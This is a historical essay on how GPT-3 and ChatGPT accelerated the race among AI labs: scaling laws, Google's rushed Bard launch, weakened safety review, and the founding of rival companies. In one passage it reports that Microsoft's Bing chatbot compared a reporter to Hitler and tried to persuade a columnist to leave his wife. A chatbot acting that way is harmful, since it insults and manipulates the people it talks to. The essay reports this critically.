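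The rule had limits as a forecast. The largest models in the study had 1.5 billion parameters, the same as GPT-2, so using the rule to justify a model a hundred times larger meant extrapolating. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, treats such laws as local fits to data, with slopes that can differ between settings. A lower loss also doesn't predict which new abilities a model will have. GPT-2's results suggested that useful ones would appear, but only a much larger model could confirm it.

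Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu found such a pattern before OpenAI did. In December 2017, Joel Hestness and colleagues reported that errors in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition all fell along a power law as the training data grew. Their study weakens the claim that OpenAI discovered something its rivals could not have known. But it also supports the claim that OpenAI made a difference, because the study was public for more than two years before GPT-3, and no other company responded by training a model of anything like that size.

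Kaplan and colleagues also recommended that developers use most of any increase in compute for a larger model and only a little for more text. With ten times the compute, they advised training a model about 5.4 times as large on about 1.9 times as much text. They recommended this even though they had found that loss falls slightly faster with more data than with more parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that training on more text also takes compute, and once that is counted, a larger model reduces loss more.

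In March 2022 DeepMind showed that this advice was wrong. It trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using about as much compute as it had spent on its earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher. Chinchilla learned from more than four times as much text and performed clearly better. DeepMind concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the compute would allow roughly 3.2 times as much of each. The research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* that a developer following this rule could match GPT-3 for about a third of the compute cost.

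For two years, the scaling method OpenAI had given its rivals was expensive, because companies that followed it built models several times larger than they needed to be. DeepMind then published a cheaper method.

### GPT-3

OpenAI published GPT-3 at the end of May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, or short pieces of text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so training GPT-3 took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3 × 10^23, operations. Rethink Priorities estimated that the final training run cost $12 million and that the whole project, including experiments and failed attempts, cost $49 million. Both figures are uncertain by a factor of about three.

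GPT-3 could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its instructions, with no further training. In June OpenAI began selling access through an API, which let customers' software send text to the model on OpenAI's computers and receive its reply. Nobody outside OpenAI could download the model.

OpenAI had tried to limit the attention the GPT-3 paper would get. Rethink Priorities estimated that OpenAI delayed publication by about four months, partly to keep a powerful model from becoming widely available too soon. One employee later described the delay as something OpenAI could do for safety, but conceded that a few months hardly counted. The researchers also kept the paper's tone restrained and wrote at length about the model's weaknesses. Interest rose sharply only when people with access to the API began posting examples on Twitter of what GPT-3 could do. Rethink Priorities ranked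 publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the biggest factor speeding up development of the models that followed, ahead of free compute for smaller groups and open-source training software. By selling access to the model while keeping it closed, OpenAI gave rivals' managers a demonstration they could try for themselves.

### Who followed, and how quickly

The table lists the main language models before and after GPT-3. Most of the announcement months after 2019 are in *LLMs Tracker* (2023), a list from the American technology think tank SCSP. The last column shows the time between the GPT-3 paper and each announcement, to the nearest month.

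| Announced | Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) | Months after GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | GPT | OpenAI | 0.117 | – |
| October 2018 | BERT (large) | Google | 0.34 | – |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 | – |
| September 2019 | Megatron | Nvidia | 8.3 | – |
| October 2019 | T5 | Google | 11 | – |
| January 2020 | Meena | Google | 2.6 | – |
| February 2020 | Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 17 | – |
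| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 | 0 |
| April 2021 | PanGu-α | Huawei and partners | 200 | 11 |
| May 2021 | HyperCLOVA | Naver (South Korea) | 204 | 12 |
| August 2021 | Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs (Israel) | 178 | 14 |
| October 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 | 16 |
| December 2021 | Gopher | DeepMind | 280 | 18 |
| February 2022 | GPT-NeoX | EleutherAI (open) | 20 | 20 |
| March 2022 | Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 | 22 |
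| April 2022 | PaLM | Google | 540 | 22 |
| May 2022 | OPT | Meta (open to researchers) | 175 | 23 |
| July 2022 | BLOOM | BigScience (open) | 176 | 25 |

The table leaves out models such as Google's Switch Transformer of January 2021, which had 1.6 trillion parameters but used only a small part of them for each token, so its size is not comparable.

DeepMind was closer behind OpenAI than announcement dates suggest. It finished training Gopher in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, and published it a year later. Rethink Priorities judged Gopher the first model to beat GPT-3. PanGu-α was larger than GPT-3 but almost certainly weaker, because its developers trained it with far less compute. Outside researchers could not obtain and examine a replica of GPT-3 until nearly two years after the GPT-3 paper.

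Rethink Priorities also concluded that most followers were held back mainly by a lack of compute, and then by a lack of engineers with experience of very large training runs. Google and DeepMind already had both, but had lacked the conviction that such models were useful and that the benefits of scaling were predictable. This is the best available evidence about GPT-3's effect on the leaders, though it is one research group's judgement, based partly on conversations with people in the field.

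Followers also paid less than OpenAI had. Meta's final training run for OPT cost about $1.7 million, roughly a seventh of OpenAI's bill for GPT-3, and its core team had 11 people, compared with 25 at OpenAI. Better chips account for much of the difference, and published methods and software account for the rest. The chips would have improved regardless of what OpenAI did. Without GPT-3, anyone considering a model of that size in 2022 would have risked much less money than OpenAI did, so it is hard to believe that nobody would have tried.

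### Whether GPT-3 was ahead of the trend

Between February 2019 and February 2020, the largest model of this kind grew elevenfold, from GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters to Turing-NLG's 17 billion. At that rate, a model with 175 billion parameters would have appeared around the end of January 2021. GPT-3, which was that size, appeared about eight months earlier. Measured from BERT in October 2018, growth was faster and GPT-3 was about six months early.

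GPT-3's training compute looks less exceptional beside that of the largest projects. Four months before the GPT-3 paper, Google had used about 1.1 × 10^23 operations to train Meena, a chatbot it never released. GPT-3 took slightly less than three times as many. Meena was a much smaller model because Google's researchers used their compute to train on the same text many times, while OpenAI put its compute into a larger model, as Kaplan and colleagues advised. The usual trend line for training compute reaches GPT-3's level only around the middle of 2022, but it describes the average notable system, and large language models often used about ten times more. A line ten times higher reaches GPT-3's level by July 2020, two months after GPT-3 appeared.

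GPT-3 was thus well above the trend in size but perhaps only slightly above it in compute. Google evidently had the resources for an experiment on nearly the same scale, but its researchers had used the compute for something else.

### What people at other laboratories said

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019 and was the last-named author of the Gopher paper. He later said that he and his colleagues wanted large language models for research on communication and safety, and that DeepMind had begun scaling them up for this reason soon after he arrived, but that "GPT-3 did add an organizational push". The Gopher paper credits OpenAI's work on GPT-3 as an inspiration.

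Irving's account supports both sides. DeepMind had begun its programme before GPT-3 became public, so the paper cannot have started it. But Irving, who helped start the programme, had come straight from OpenAI, and he thought GPT-3 made the rest of DeepMind take the work more seriously. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate OpenAI's influence on his new employer.

Google took longer, announcing PaLM, its first published model of this type larger than GPT-3, in April 2022. Iulia Turc, a former Google software engineer who worked on BERT, thought that Google clearly had the resources to build an equivalent of GPT-3 before OpenAI did, but she was unsure whether it would have been a priority. A researcher who had trained large language models at an AI safety laboratory similarly recalled that several groups were building larger models every few months, with better results each time, but that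 not everyone could see that size was the main reason.

EleutherAI, a volunteer collective, formed to reproduce GPT-3, and Meta built OPT to replicate it. Neither project would have existed in that form without GPT-3. GPT-3's influence on Microsoft and Nvidia is harder to judge, because each had held the record for the largest model of this kind before GPT-3 and might have kept building larger models anyway.

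### How much of this OpenAI brought forward

OpenAI's bet on scale very probably made large language models arrive earlier. Google had the hardware and the Transformer, and Baidu's study had been available since 2017, but before OpenAI nobody had spent the money to find out what a model with more than 100 billion parameters could do. DeepMind caught up in seven months, which suggests that the main obstacle had been doubt about the result. This is also a reason to think OpenAI's effect was limited, since a company that could catch up so quickly was not many years from building such a model on its own. Rethink Priorities thought that without OpenAI's papers another developer would have found the same things within months, or at most a year and a half.

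The case against OpenAI's decision to publish is weaker than the case against its bet on scaling. Much of the recipe was already public, and OpenAI's addition, on how to allocate compute, was mistaken. The proof that scaling worked and the publicity around it did more to spread the approach. If OpenAI had trained GPT-3 and kept quiet, DeepMind would still have learned of it from Irving, and other staff would have carried the news as they changed jobs. But EleutherAI and Meta would have had nothing to copy, and Google's managers would have had less reason to revise their priorities.

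GPT-3 also increased the number of serious competitors. By September 2022 there were at least ten other roughly similar models, in China, South Korea, Israel, Europe and the United States, and well-funded companies or their partners had developed nearly all of them. OpenAI's effect on the safety margin is less clear from this period. DeepMind quickly matched GPT-3 with Gopher, but then held back the paper for about nine months, partly to delay wide access to a powerful model.

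## ChatGPT and Google's response, 2022–2023

Google's response to ChatGPT is the clearest case of OpenAI influencing a rival. Google had two chatbots before ChatGPT and offered neither to the general public. Its researchers described Meena in January 2020, and the company announced a successor, LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), in May 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Less than four months later, Google opened a waiting list in the United States and Britain for a chatbot built on LaMDA. Journalists obtained Google memos and a recording of a meeting at the time, and Google executives have since discussed the episode publicly, one of them under oath.

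### Why Google kept its chatbots private

The researchers who built Google's early chatbot thought it would change how people searched the internet. Executives would not release it because they feared it would harm Google's reputation and search advertising income, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened*. They also worried about worsening a long-running dispute with publishers, since a chatbot that condenses many websites into one paragraph gives people less reason to visit them.

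That report came out in 2023, when people at Google had a motive to explain why a much smaller company had beaten them. Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice-president of research at Google, spoke to the Associated Press before that motive existed, four weeks before ChatGPT appeared. O'Brien (2023) reported in *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* that Ghahramani said Google did not want to let people mass-produce material without any controls, "not at this stage", and that he did not think it would be responsible for Google to lead the way.

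Google did let a few people try LaMDA. It invited several authors, including the novelist Robin Sloan, to write with a tool based on the model, and in May 2022 it announced AI Test Kitchen, an app for limited public trials. Sloan was impressed at first and then disappointed "in a thousand little ways", though he believed Google was sincere about being careful. In April 2026, according to PPC Land, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, recalled that the version he had seen inside the company was "a lot more toxic" and that Google had "a higher bar" for releases.

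Google's caution also suited its business. Search brought in about 60 percent of the 2022 revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to Fortune. Wrong answers from a chatbot could drive users away, and good ones could stop them clicking on advertisements. According to CNBC's *Google is asking employees to test potential ChatGPT competitors* (2023), Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, told staff soon after ChatGPT's launch that Google faced much more "reputational risk" than a small start-up and was moving "more conservatively" for that reason. This doesn't show how careful Google would have been if a chatbot had been good for its profits. Google also had very little to lose by waiting as long as no other company offered a popular chatbot.

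### OpenAI's decision to launch

ChatGPT was a version of GPT-3.5, an improved descendant of GPT-3, that OpenAI had trained to hold a conversation, partly by using people's ratings of its answers. OpenAI put it online for free as a "research preview", saying it wanted to learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses from its users.

Competition seems to have influenced when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI's managers told staff in mid-November to get a chatbot ready in about two weeks. This surprised some employees, who had expected to release GPT-4 early in the new year instead, since OpenAI had finished training it in August. Some executives feared that another company would release a chatbot first, and thought feedback on an older model would help them improve GPT-4. The Atlantic later reported that the rival they had in mind was Anthropic,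 which did have an unreleased chatbot, Claude. Both accounts come from unnamed employees, but they were published nine months apart and agree on the motive. If they are right, OpenAI was already reacting to a race when it released ChatGPT, which then intensified that race.

OpenAI's staff did not expect much of a reaction. According to The Atlantic, some of them bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. *OpenAI's ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution. Should Google be worried?* (Carpenter, 2022) reported that it had more than a million users by 5 December. The investor Elad Gil, who had spoken to some of the people who worked on ChatGPT, called it "a little bit of a buried launch" on the podcast Cheeky Pint. So OpenAI's leaders probably did not mean to start a scramble at Google. But they had just changed their own plans because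 a competitor might release a chatbot, so they could hardly have thought that competitors would not react to theirs.

OpenAI's board had even less warning. Helen Toner, a member until she helped dismiss Altman in November 2023, said on a podcast in May 2024 that nobody had told the board in advance and that its members learned of ChatGPT on Twitter. She must have meant the outside members, because Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also on the board. Altman replied that he disagreed with her recollection and had talked to the board a great deal about plans for releasing OpenAI's models. Both may be right, since he could have discussed the general plan without mentioning this launch. Either way, the outside directors, whose job was to hold the company to its mission, had no chance to ask how Google might respond.

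### From the "code red" to Bard

Google's managers reacted within three weeks of ChatGPT's release. ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT* summarised a New York Times report based on internal memos and a recording of a meeting. Pichai had "upended" the work of several groups, and managers moved people from research, trust and safety, and other departments to build AI prototypes and products in time for a conference in May. In the recorded meeting, one executive said smaller organisations had "fewer concerns" about releasing such tools. Executives also discussed capping prototypes at 500,000 users and warning those users that the software might produce false or offensive statements.

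People at Google called the company's response to ChatGPT a "code red", a phrase OpenAI's managers would use in 2025 when Google was catching up with them. Pichai later denied having declared one, according to Briefly's *Google is now the best at AI*. But he did ask Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for help, and they met executives to discuss AI strategy, according to Tabahriti's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*, which cites The New York Times. Both had given up their management jobs more than three years earlier.

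In January 2023 CNBC saw documents from inside the project. According to one memo, managers had told the LaMDA team to prioritize a rival product "as a result of ChatGPT". The work took precedence over other projects in the short term, and the memo's author advised some employees to stop attending unrelated meetings. For OpenAI's earlier years, almost nobody has written evidence of a Google manager telling staff to change their work because of an OpenAI release.

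Google's cloud division ran a related project called Atlas. Other employees tested Apprentice Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA that could discuss recent events, which ChatGPT could not do at the time. A third team tried out a search page that answered questions in a grey bubble above the usual links. Staff also compared LaMDA with ChatGPT. One employee noted with amazement that ChatGPT would pass Google's interview for a junior programming job. However, LaMDA correctly answered a riddle about how many people were in a room, and ChatGPT did not. These few hand-picked examples are weak evidence, but they are consistent with Google's claim that it had the technology and had chosen not to release it.

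Microsoft then gave Google a second reason to hurry. Reports appeared on 4 January that Microsoft would add ChatGPT's technology to its search engine, Bing, and later that month it announced a further investment in OpenAI, reportedly worth $10 billion. On 2 February, Microsoft invited journalists to an event on the 7th, and Pichai promised investors that people would be able to use Google's newest language models "very soon".

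Google announced Bard on 6 February, a day before Microsoft's event. Bove (2023) reported in *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* that only "trusted testers" could use it at first, with a public release to follow "in the coming weeks". In a demonstration Google published, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system, which another telescope had taken years earlier. Alphabet's market value fell by about $100 billion after people noticed the error.

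Microsoft presented the new Bing on 7 February. Nadella told The Verge that he hoped Google would "come out and show that they can dance", and that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made it dance. remio's *Google's Bard Launch* treats the remark as a sign that Microsoft meant to use AI against Google's hold on search. Nadella had wanted to catch up with Google in AI since at least 2019, when Scott's worried email helped persuade him to fund OpenAI.

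Elizabeth Reid, a Google vice-president in charge of search, later testified at the US government's antitrust trial that nobody could conclude Google had rushed Bard out. She said that Microsoft's announcement also contained errors, and that Google had been hesitant because the technology made mistakes. Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts?* called this an attempt to rewrite history, because less than 24 hours before Microsoft's event, Google had announced a product that the public could not yet use.

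Both sides have a point, because Google's chatbot and its announcement had different causes. Google had begun testing Apprentice Bard before Microsoft sent out invitations to its event, so the event cannot explain why Google was building a chatbot. But the event very probably explains why Google announced one on a Monday, six weeks before anyone outside a small group could try it.

### Merging two laboratories and building Gemini

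Bard opened to the public on 21 March, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Google limited the length of conversations and kept Bard on a separate site from its search engine, according to Fortune (2023). Mollman (2023) reported that ten days later Pichai would not commit Google to a six-month pause in training the most advanced systems, which Musk and many others had called for in an open letter.

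In April 2023 Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind into one laboratory, Google DeepMind, led by Hassabis. This reversed years of policy. DeepMind had spent much of the previous decade negotiating for more independence from Google, until talks failed in 2021. Pichai told The Verge's podcast *Decoder* in May 2026 that combining two world-class groups had been "like saying, go put Stanford and MIT together". In the same interview, summarised by PPC Land (2026), he described the merger as part of a response to ChatGPT, saying that Google had the technology but its structure was too slow for the moment. To speed up decisions, he also set up and ran a weekly review that every AI product had to pass through before reaching users.

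Google also became more secretive. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Dean had told researchers in February to publish findings only after Google had turned them into products. Three months before, Ghahramani had been proud of how much AI research Google published for others to build on. The change is a small example of the effect in Gan's model, in which laboratories gain more from speed when they keep their findings to themselves.

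At its developer conference in May, Google presented a new language model, PaLM 2, and said it was developing a more powerful family called Gemini. Bloomberg reported that managers had told teams to add generative AI within months to every Google product with more than a billion users. The Decoder's *ChatGPT success unsettles Google* relayed one unnamed employee's description of this as "throwing spaghetti at the wall". A Google spokesperson said that the company had mainly encouraged employees to test its AI products internally.

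Google launched Gemini on 6 December 2023. It said the largest version did better than GPT-4 on 30 of 32 standard tests, but it did not release that version until February 2024. Bard users got a smaller version in the meantime. Google had to match GPT-4, which OpenAI was already developing when it released ChatGPT (Fortune, 2023).

### What happened to safety review

In February 2023, a Google employee wrote in a message to colleagues that Bard was "worse than useless" and pleaded with the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people saw the message, and many agreed, according to Windows Central's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard* (2023), which relied on a Bloomberg investigation. The employee may have been more concerned about Bard's accuracy than about any danger. Still, Google's leaders launched it in March knowing that many of their employees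 thought it was not ready.

Bloomberg's sources made a more serious claim, that Jen Gennai, who led Google's work on AI governance, had overruled a risk assessment in which her own team concluded that Bard was not ready. Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to a group of senior leaders, who approved "a limited experimental launch" with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Both sides agree that reviewers raised risks and that more senior people then allowed the launch, but outsiders cannot tell how serious those risks were without seeing the assessment.

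Other accounts of how Google cut its checks come from unnamed sources. A Google employee told Fortune (2023) in February that the company had accelerated its AI projects and was "trying to respond super quickly". In October people who had worked on Bard told The Information that managers urged them to work at "Bard speed". Lawyers could review a new feature within a day, and features that would once have taken a quarter to prepare took a week. These sources all describe Google speeding up, and some were pleased by it, so they were not all critics. But faster legal review does not necessarily mean less safety testing, and nobody has published how many hours Google spent testing Bard or how many it would normally have spent.

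The December reassignments of trust and safety staff to product teams are similarly ambiguous, because they might have left fewer people to check the products or brought the checks in earlier. Google also kept some of the limits its executives had discussed in December. It began with a small group of testers, then used a waiting list and restricted the length of conversations.

Microsoft moved faster, but its public results were worse. Within days of the launch, Bing's chatbot compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler and tried to persuade a New York Times columnist to leave his wife. Both journalists published what the chatbot had written. Either Microsoft's tests had missed this behaviour or its managers had tolerated it. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations.

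Microsoft's carelessness began before ChatGPT's release. The company was already testing a Bing chatbot in India in autumn 2022, and on 23 November, a week before the release, a user complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot was rude. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the approval of a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it and said the board had approved later tests.

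In October 2022, after Microsoft had cut its ethics and society team to about seven people, John Montgomery, a vice-president for AI, told those who remained that Nadella and Scott were putting very high pressure on staff to get OpenAI's models to customers at "a very high speed", according to a recording obtained by the technology newsletter Platformer. Microsoft dissolved the team the following March but kept a separate office that set its rules for responsible AI. OpenAI probably did help to reduce the safety margin at Microsoft, but it did so by supplying the models, and the pressure began before ChatGPT was released.

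### What Google would have done without ChatGPT

Some of Google's plans for 2023 were not a response to ChatGPT. It was already letting more people try LaMDA through AI Test Kitchen. In September 2022 DeepMind published a paper on Sparrow, a chatbot that followed a set of rules and backed up its answers with evidence. Hassabis told Time in January 2023 that he was considering a private trial of Sparrow later that year. PaLM was already finished, and Google's researchers would have built a successor anyway.

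At a conference in October 2025, Pichai said, "Credit to OpenAI, they put it out first", NDTV reported. He added that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched its own chatbot a few months later, though the chatbot still had many problems. If that is right, ChatGPT barely changed when the public got a Google chatbot, because Bard opened less than four months after ChatGPT.

This is hard to reconcile with what Google's managers did at the time. If Google had been a few months from launching a chatbot, it would not have needed to call back its founders or tell the LaMDA team to drop its other work. In the month OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Ghahramani did not sound like someone preparing a public release. Pichai also has a reason to play down how badly OpenAI surprised him.

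Bard, the chatbot that Google released, is even stronger evidence. It ran on a version of LaMDA, the family of models that Google had judged unfit for general release. Apprentice Bard's answers had improved in the weeks before launch, but Google employees were still calling it useless. So Google had probably lowered its standard more than it had improved the model. This fits the pattern that Fernández Domingos and Han found in their experiment, where a player became more likely to choose the unsafe option after a rival had done so. Without ChatGPT, Google might well have spent 2023 on larger private trials and opened a chatbot to everyone late that year or in 2024. That would mean ChatGPT sped up the release by about six months to a year, although no known Google document gives a planned date.

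If OpenAI had kept working with Microsoft but never released ChatGPT, Microsoft would probably still have launched its chatbot in early 2023, since it had been working on it before November. The new Bing came ten weeks after ChatGPT, so by that reasoning ChatGPT put pressure on Google only about ten weeks earlier. But Bing handled a small share of the world's searches, and a chatbot there might not have alarmed Google as much as ChatGPT's first million users did. Google's managers had reorganised their teams before Microsoft announced anything.

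The merger and Gemini are easier to attribute to OpenAI than to ChatGPT in particular. Brain and DeepMind had been building separate large language models and competing for the same chips, which was wasteful whatever OpenAI did. GPT-4 would have exposed the waste in March 2023 even if ChatGPT had never appeared. But Google had let the two laboratories work this way for years, and Fortune (2026) also attributes the merger to rivals such as ChatGPT. Pichai's statement that he reorganised in response is more believable than his claim about launching a chatbot soon, because in it he concedes that Google was unprepared. The merger probably also sped up research, since it let Google put more of its best people and computers behind one model. It certainly intensified competition, because OpenAI now faced a single, better-equipped rival.

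Hassabis has since argued for moving first. He told an interviewer in early 2026 that if Google did not disrupt itself, "someone else will". By June he was worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories, in what he called "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

Google was much slower to change its search engine, which earned most of its money, than to release Bard, which earned none. In June, Fortune (2023) described Pichai as trying to win the contest "with one hand tied behind his back", because he was still cautious about putting AI into search. Google did not show AI-written answers to search users in general until May 2024, about eighteen months after ChatGPT appeared.

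## New rivals, new money and the pace after ChatGPT

Google existed long before OpenAI and would have built language models anyway, so OpenAI's effect on competition is easier to see in companies that did not exist in 2015 or that took little interest in chatbots before ChatGPT. People from OpenAI founded some of these companies, while OpenAI gave others only a sense of urgency.

| Company | Founded or changed course | Connection with OpenAI | First model or product afterwards |
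|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early 2021 | OpenAI staff founded it | Claude, March 2023 |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | Ilya Sutskever co-founded it | None by the end of 2025 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | OpenAI's former technology chief founded it | Tinker, October 2025 |
| xAI | July 2023 | Elon Musk founded it to compete with OpenAI | Grok, November 2023 |
| Meta | Early 2023 | It already had language models, but gave them priority after ChatGPT | LLaMA, February 2023 |
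| Baidu | Early 2023 | It already had language models, but hurried out a chatbot after ChatGPT | Ernie Bot, March 2023 |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | A Chinese hedge fund founded it, with no direct link | DeepSeek Coder, November 2023 |

### Why Anthropic's founders left

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president for research and led the GPT-3 project. Perrigo reported in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 Time profile, that Amodei and six senior colleagues resigned in late 2020 and founded Anthropic early the next year. Seven more OpenAI employees soon joined them. The founding team included several people who had worked out the scaling laws.

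They left partly because they thought OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety, according to Fortune. Amodei has also said he had lost trust in the sincerity of OpenAI's leaders, who made the key decisions about governance, safety studies and releases without him, even though he was in charge of GPT-3 (The Decoder).

A 2026 Wall Street Journal account, which the Greek newspaper To Vima carried, adds years of quarrels over power and credit. In 2018 Amodei agreed to stay at OpenAI if Greg Brockman and Sutskever were not in charge, then learned that Sam Altman had told them they could fire him. Amodei later kept Brockman off the language-model project. When Altman visited in late 2020 to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. The Journal's reporters interviewed current and former employees of both companies,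 so this is probably not just one side's version.

Musk told The Economist in July 2026 that Anthropic's founders "didn't trust Sam Altman" and that otherwise "they would still be at OpenAI", as The Indian Express reported. Other accounts support the claim of distrust. The claim that they would otherwise have stayed is weaker, and Musk had a motive to blame Altman, having just lost a lawsuit against him. Amodei had already considered quitting years earlier, when Brockman suggested selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, which include Russia and China. Amodei would still have objected to Brockman even if he had trusted Altman completely.

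The journalist Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025) that Anthropic's founders also left when they did because they expected the cost of training a competitive model to keep rising, so anyone who wanted to start a rival had to do it soon. They had learned this from their own research at OpenAI. Amodei was working at Google before he joined OpenAI in 2016, and without OpenAI he might well have stayed there. OpenAI brought him together with most of his future co-founders and gave them the computers to test their ideas about scale. Anthropic is therefore the clearest example of a strong competitor that would probably not have existed without OpenAI, whoever was at fault for the split.

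### Whether a safety-minded offshoot added to the race

Anthropic at first tried not to start a race. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Amodei said on a podcast in February 2026 that he had feared an arms race, and that "probably the world gained a few months" because Anthropic waited. He thought Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI by waiting (NDTV).

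The gain may have been smaller than he thinks. ChatGPT appeared about three months after he decided to hold Claude back, and OpenAI reportedly hurried the launch partly because it feared Anthropic. Competitors apparently knew about Claude even though the public did not. Anthropic's existence may therefore have hastened ChatGPT's release, even though the company delayed Claude's.

Perrigo also reported that some critics thought Anthropic's frontier models made the competition more dangerous despite its safety research. A new company near the front takes researchers and chips from others, which might slow them down. But it also shows investors that a start-up can compete with Google, and it gives every other company one more product to match. In May 2023, for example, Anthropic raised the amount of text Claude could handle at once to 100,000 tokens, about three times the limit of the largest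 version of GPT-4. Six months later, OpenAI announced a version of GPT-4 that could handle 128,000. OpenAI might have made that improvement anyway, but probably more slowly.

Anthropic had anticipated this objection. It argued that some dangers might appear only in very capable models, so safety researchers needed access to them. It admitted a difficult trade-off, because research done for safety could speed up the use of dangerous technology. It therefore generally did not publish work on making models more capable, and said it had begun offering Claude only once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

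Anthropic was soon trying to lead. In April 2023 TechCrunch obtained a fundraising document in which the company planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available, and argued that companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. That belief makes a race dangerous because a company that holds it has a strong reason not to wait.

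Amodei answers that a company at the front can get others to adopt better safety practices, which addresses the safety margin but not the critics' point about pace. He has compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each act in their own interest end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Holding Claude back in 2022 was the cooperative choice, but OpenAI released ChatGPT and benefited commercially.

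Anthropic is now a large business as well as a safety laboratory. In 2024 it expected about $850 million in revenue, according to a report on the business of AI that the journalist Brian Merchant wrote for the AI Now Institute, a research group. By August 2026 it was on course for $65 billion a year (Kahn (2026)).

### Other departures, and Musk's return

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after he helped to dismiss Altman. The next month he founded Safe Superintelligence with the investor Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, another former OpenAI researcher. They said the company would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, its only planned product, so that commercial pressure could not distract it. Investors had put in about $3 billion by the spring of 2025. The company has probably added less to the race than its funding suggests, because competitors have had no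 product to react to, but it does compete with them for researchers and chips.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab with several former colleagues in February 2025 to make AI that people could understand better and adapt to their own needs. The company raised $2 billion before it had a product, then released Tinker, a tool for adapting other developers' models. In January 2026 two of her co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, went back to OpenAI. As their return shows, the new companies are partly dividing up the same small group of experts, so adding competitors does not necessarily make research faster.

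Musk founded xAI in reaction to OpenAI. He registered the company in March 2023, the month he signed the open letter for a pause, and announced it in July. Hagy (2023), in *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing*, quoted him as saying that AGI seemed certain to happen, so one could "either be a spectator or a participant", and that he did not want one company to dominate AI. Altman had made almost the same argument to him about Google in 2015, whereas xAI was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI.

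Musk might have started an AI company without ChatGPT, since he had wanted to build AGI at Tesla in 2018. But he did nothing comparable in the five years after leaving OpenAI's board, so OpenAI's success probably had a lot to do with the timing. He caught up quickly. xAI merged with SpaceX in 2026 and released Grok 4.5 that July. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked the model above every model not made by Anthropic, according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*. OpenAI released a new model the same day, so that ranking may not have lasted.

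### Meta, China and DeepSeek

Meta's researchers copied GPT-3 in 2022 with little support from the company's leaders, who, Hao reports, had not been interested when the researchers asked for more computing power after GPT-3. After ChatGPT appeared, Meta trained its next model, LLaMA, between December 2022 and February 2023. Mark Zuckerberg announced a new group for generative AI three days after LLaMA's release. The researchers must have planned LLaMA before they could train it, so ChatGPT cannot have been its origin, but ChatGPT is a much better explanation for Zuckerberg's sudden interest.

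Meta gave researchers LLaMA's trained parameters, or weights, and somebody leaked them online within about a week. Small teams could then adapt a strong model without paying to train one. Zuckerberg later said he wanted open models partly so that Meta would never depend on a competitor's closed system. Meta itself had fallen behind by April 2025, when its best new model scored 132.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' results on many tests, and Google's best scored 144.0 (Epoch AI).

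Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, had published language models since 2019 and trained one with 260 billion parameters in 2021. It presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023, using recorded demonstrations. Its chief executive, Robin Li, admitted that the chatbot was imperfect and said he was launching it because of market demand. Like Google, Baidu already had the technology and decided to release it because of outside pressure.

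Other Chinese companies followed within months. The founder of another search engine set up Baichuan in April 2023, and it had a model by June. Alibaba released its Qwen models that year. Hao found that China's technology companies had seen GPT-3 as one research project among many, and that ChatGPT persuaded them and their investors to spend heavily. By late 2025 Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek had the highest-scoring Chinese models. Since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 (Epoch AI).

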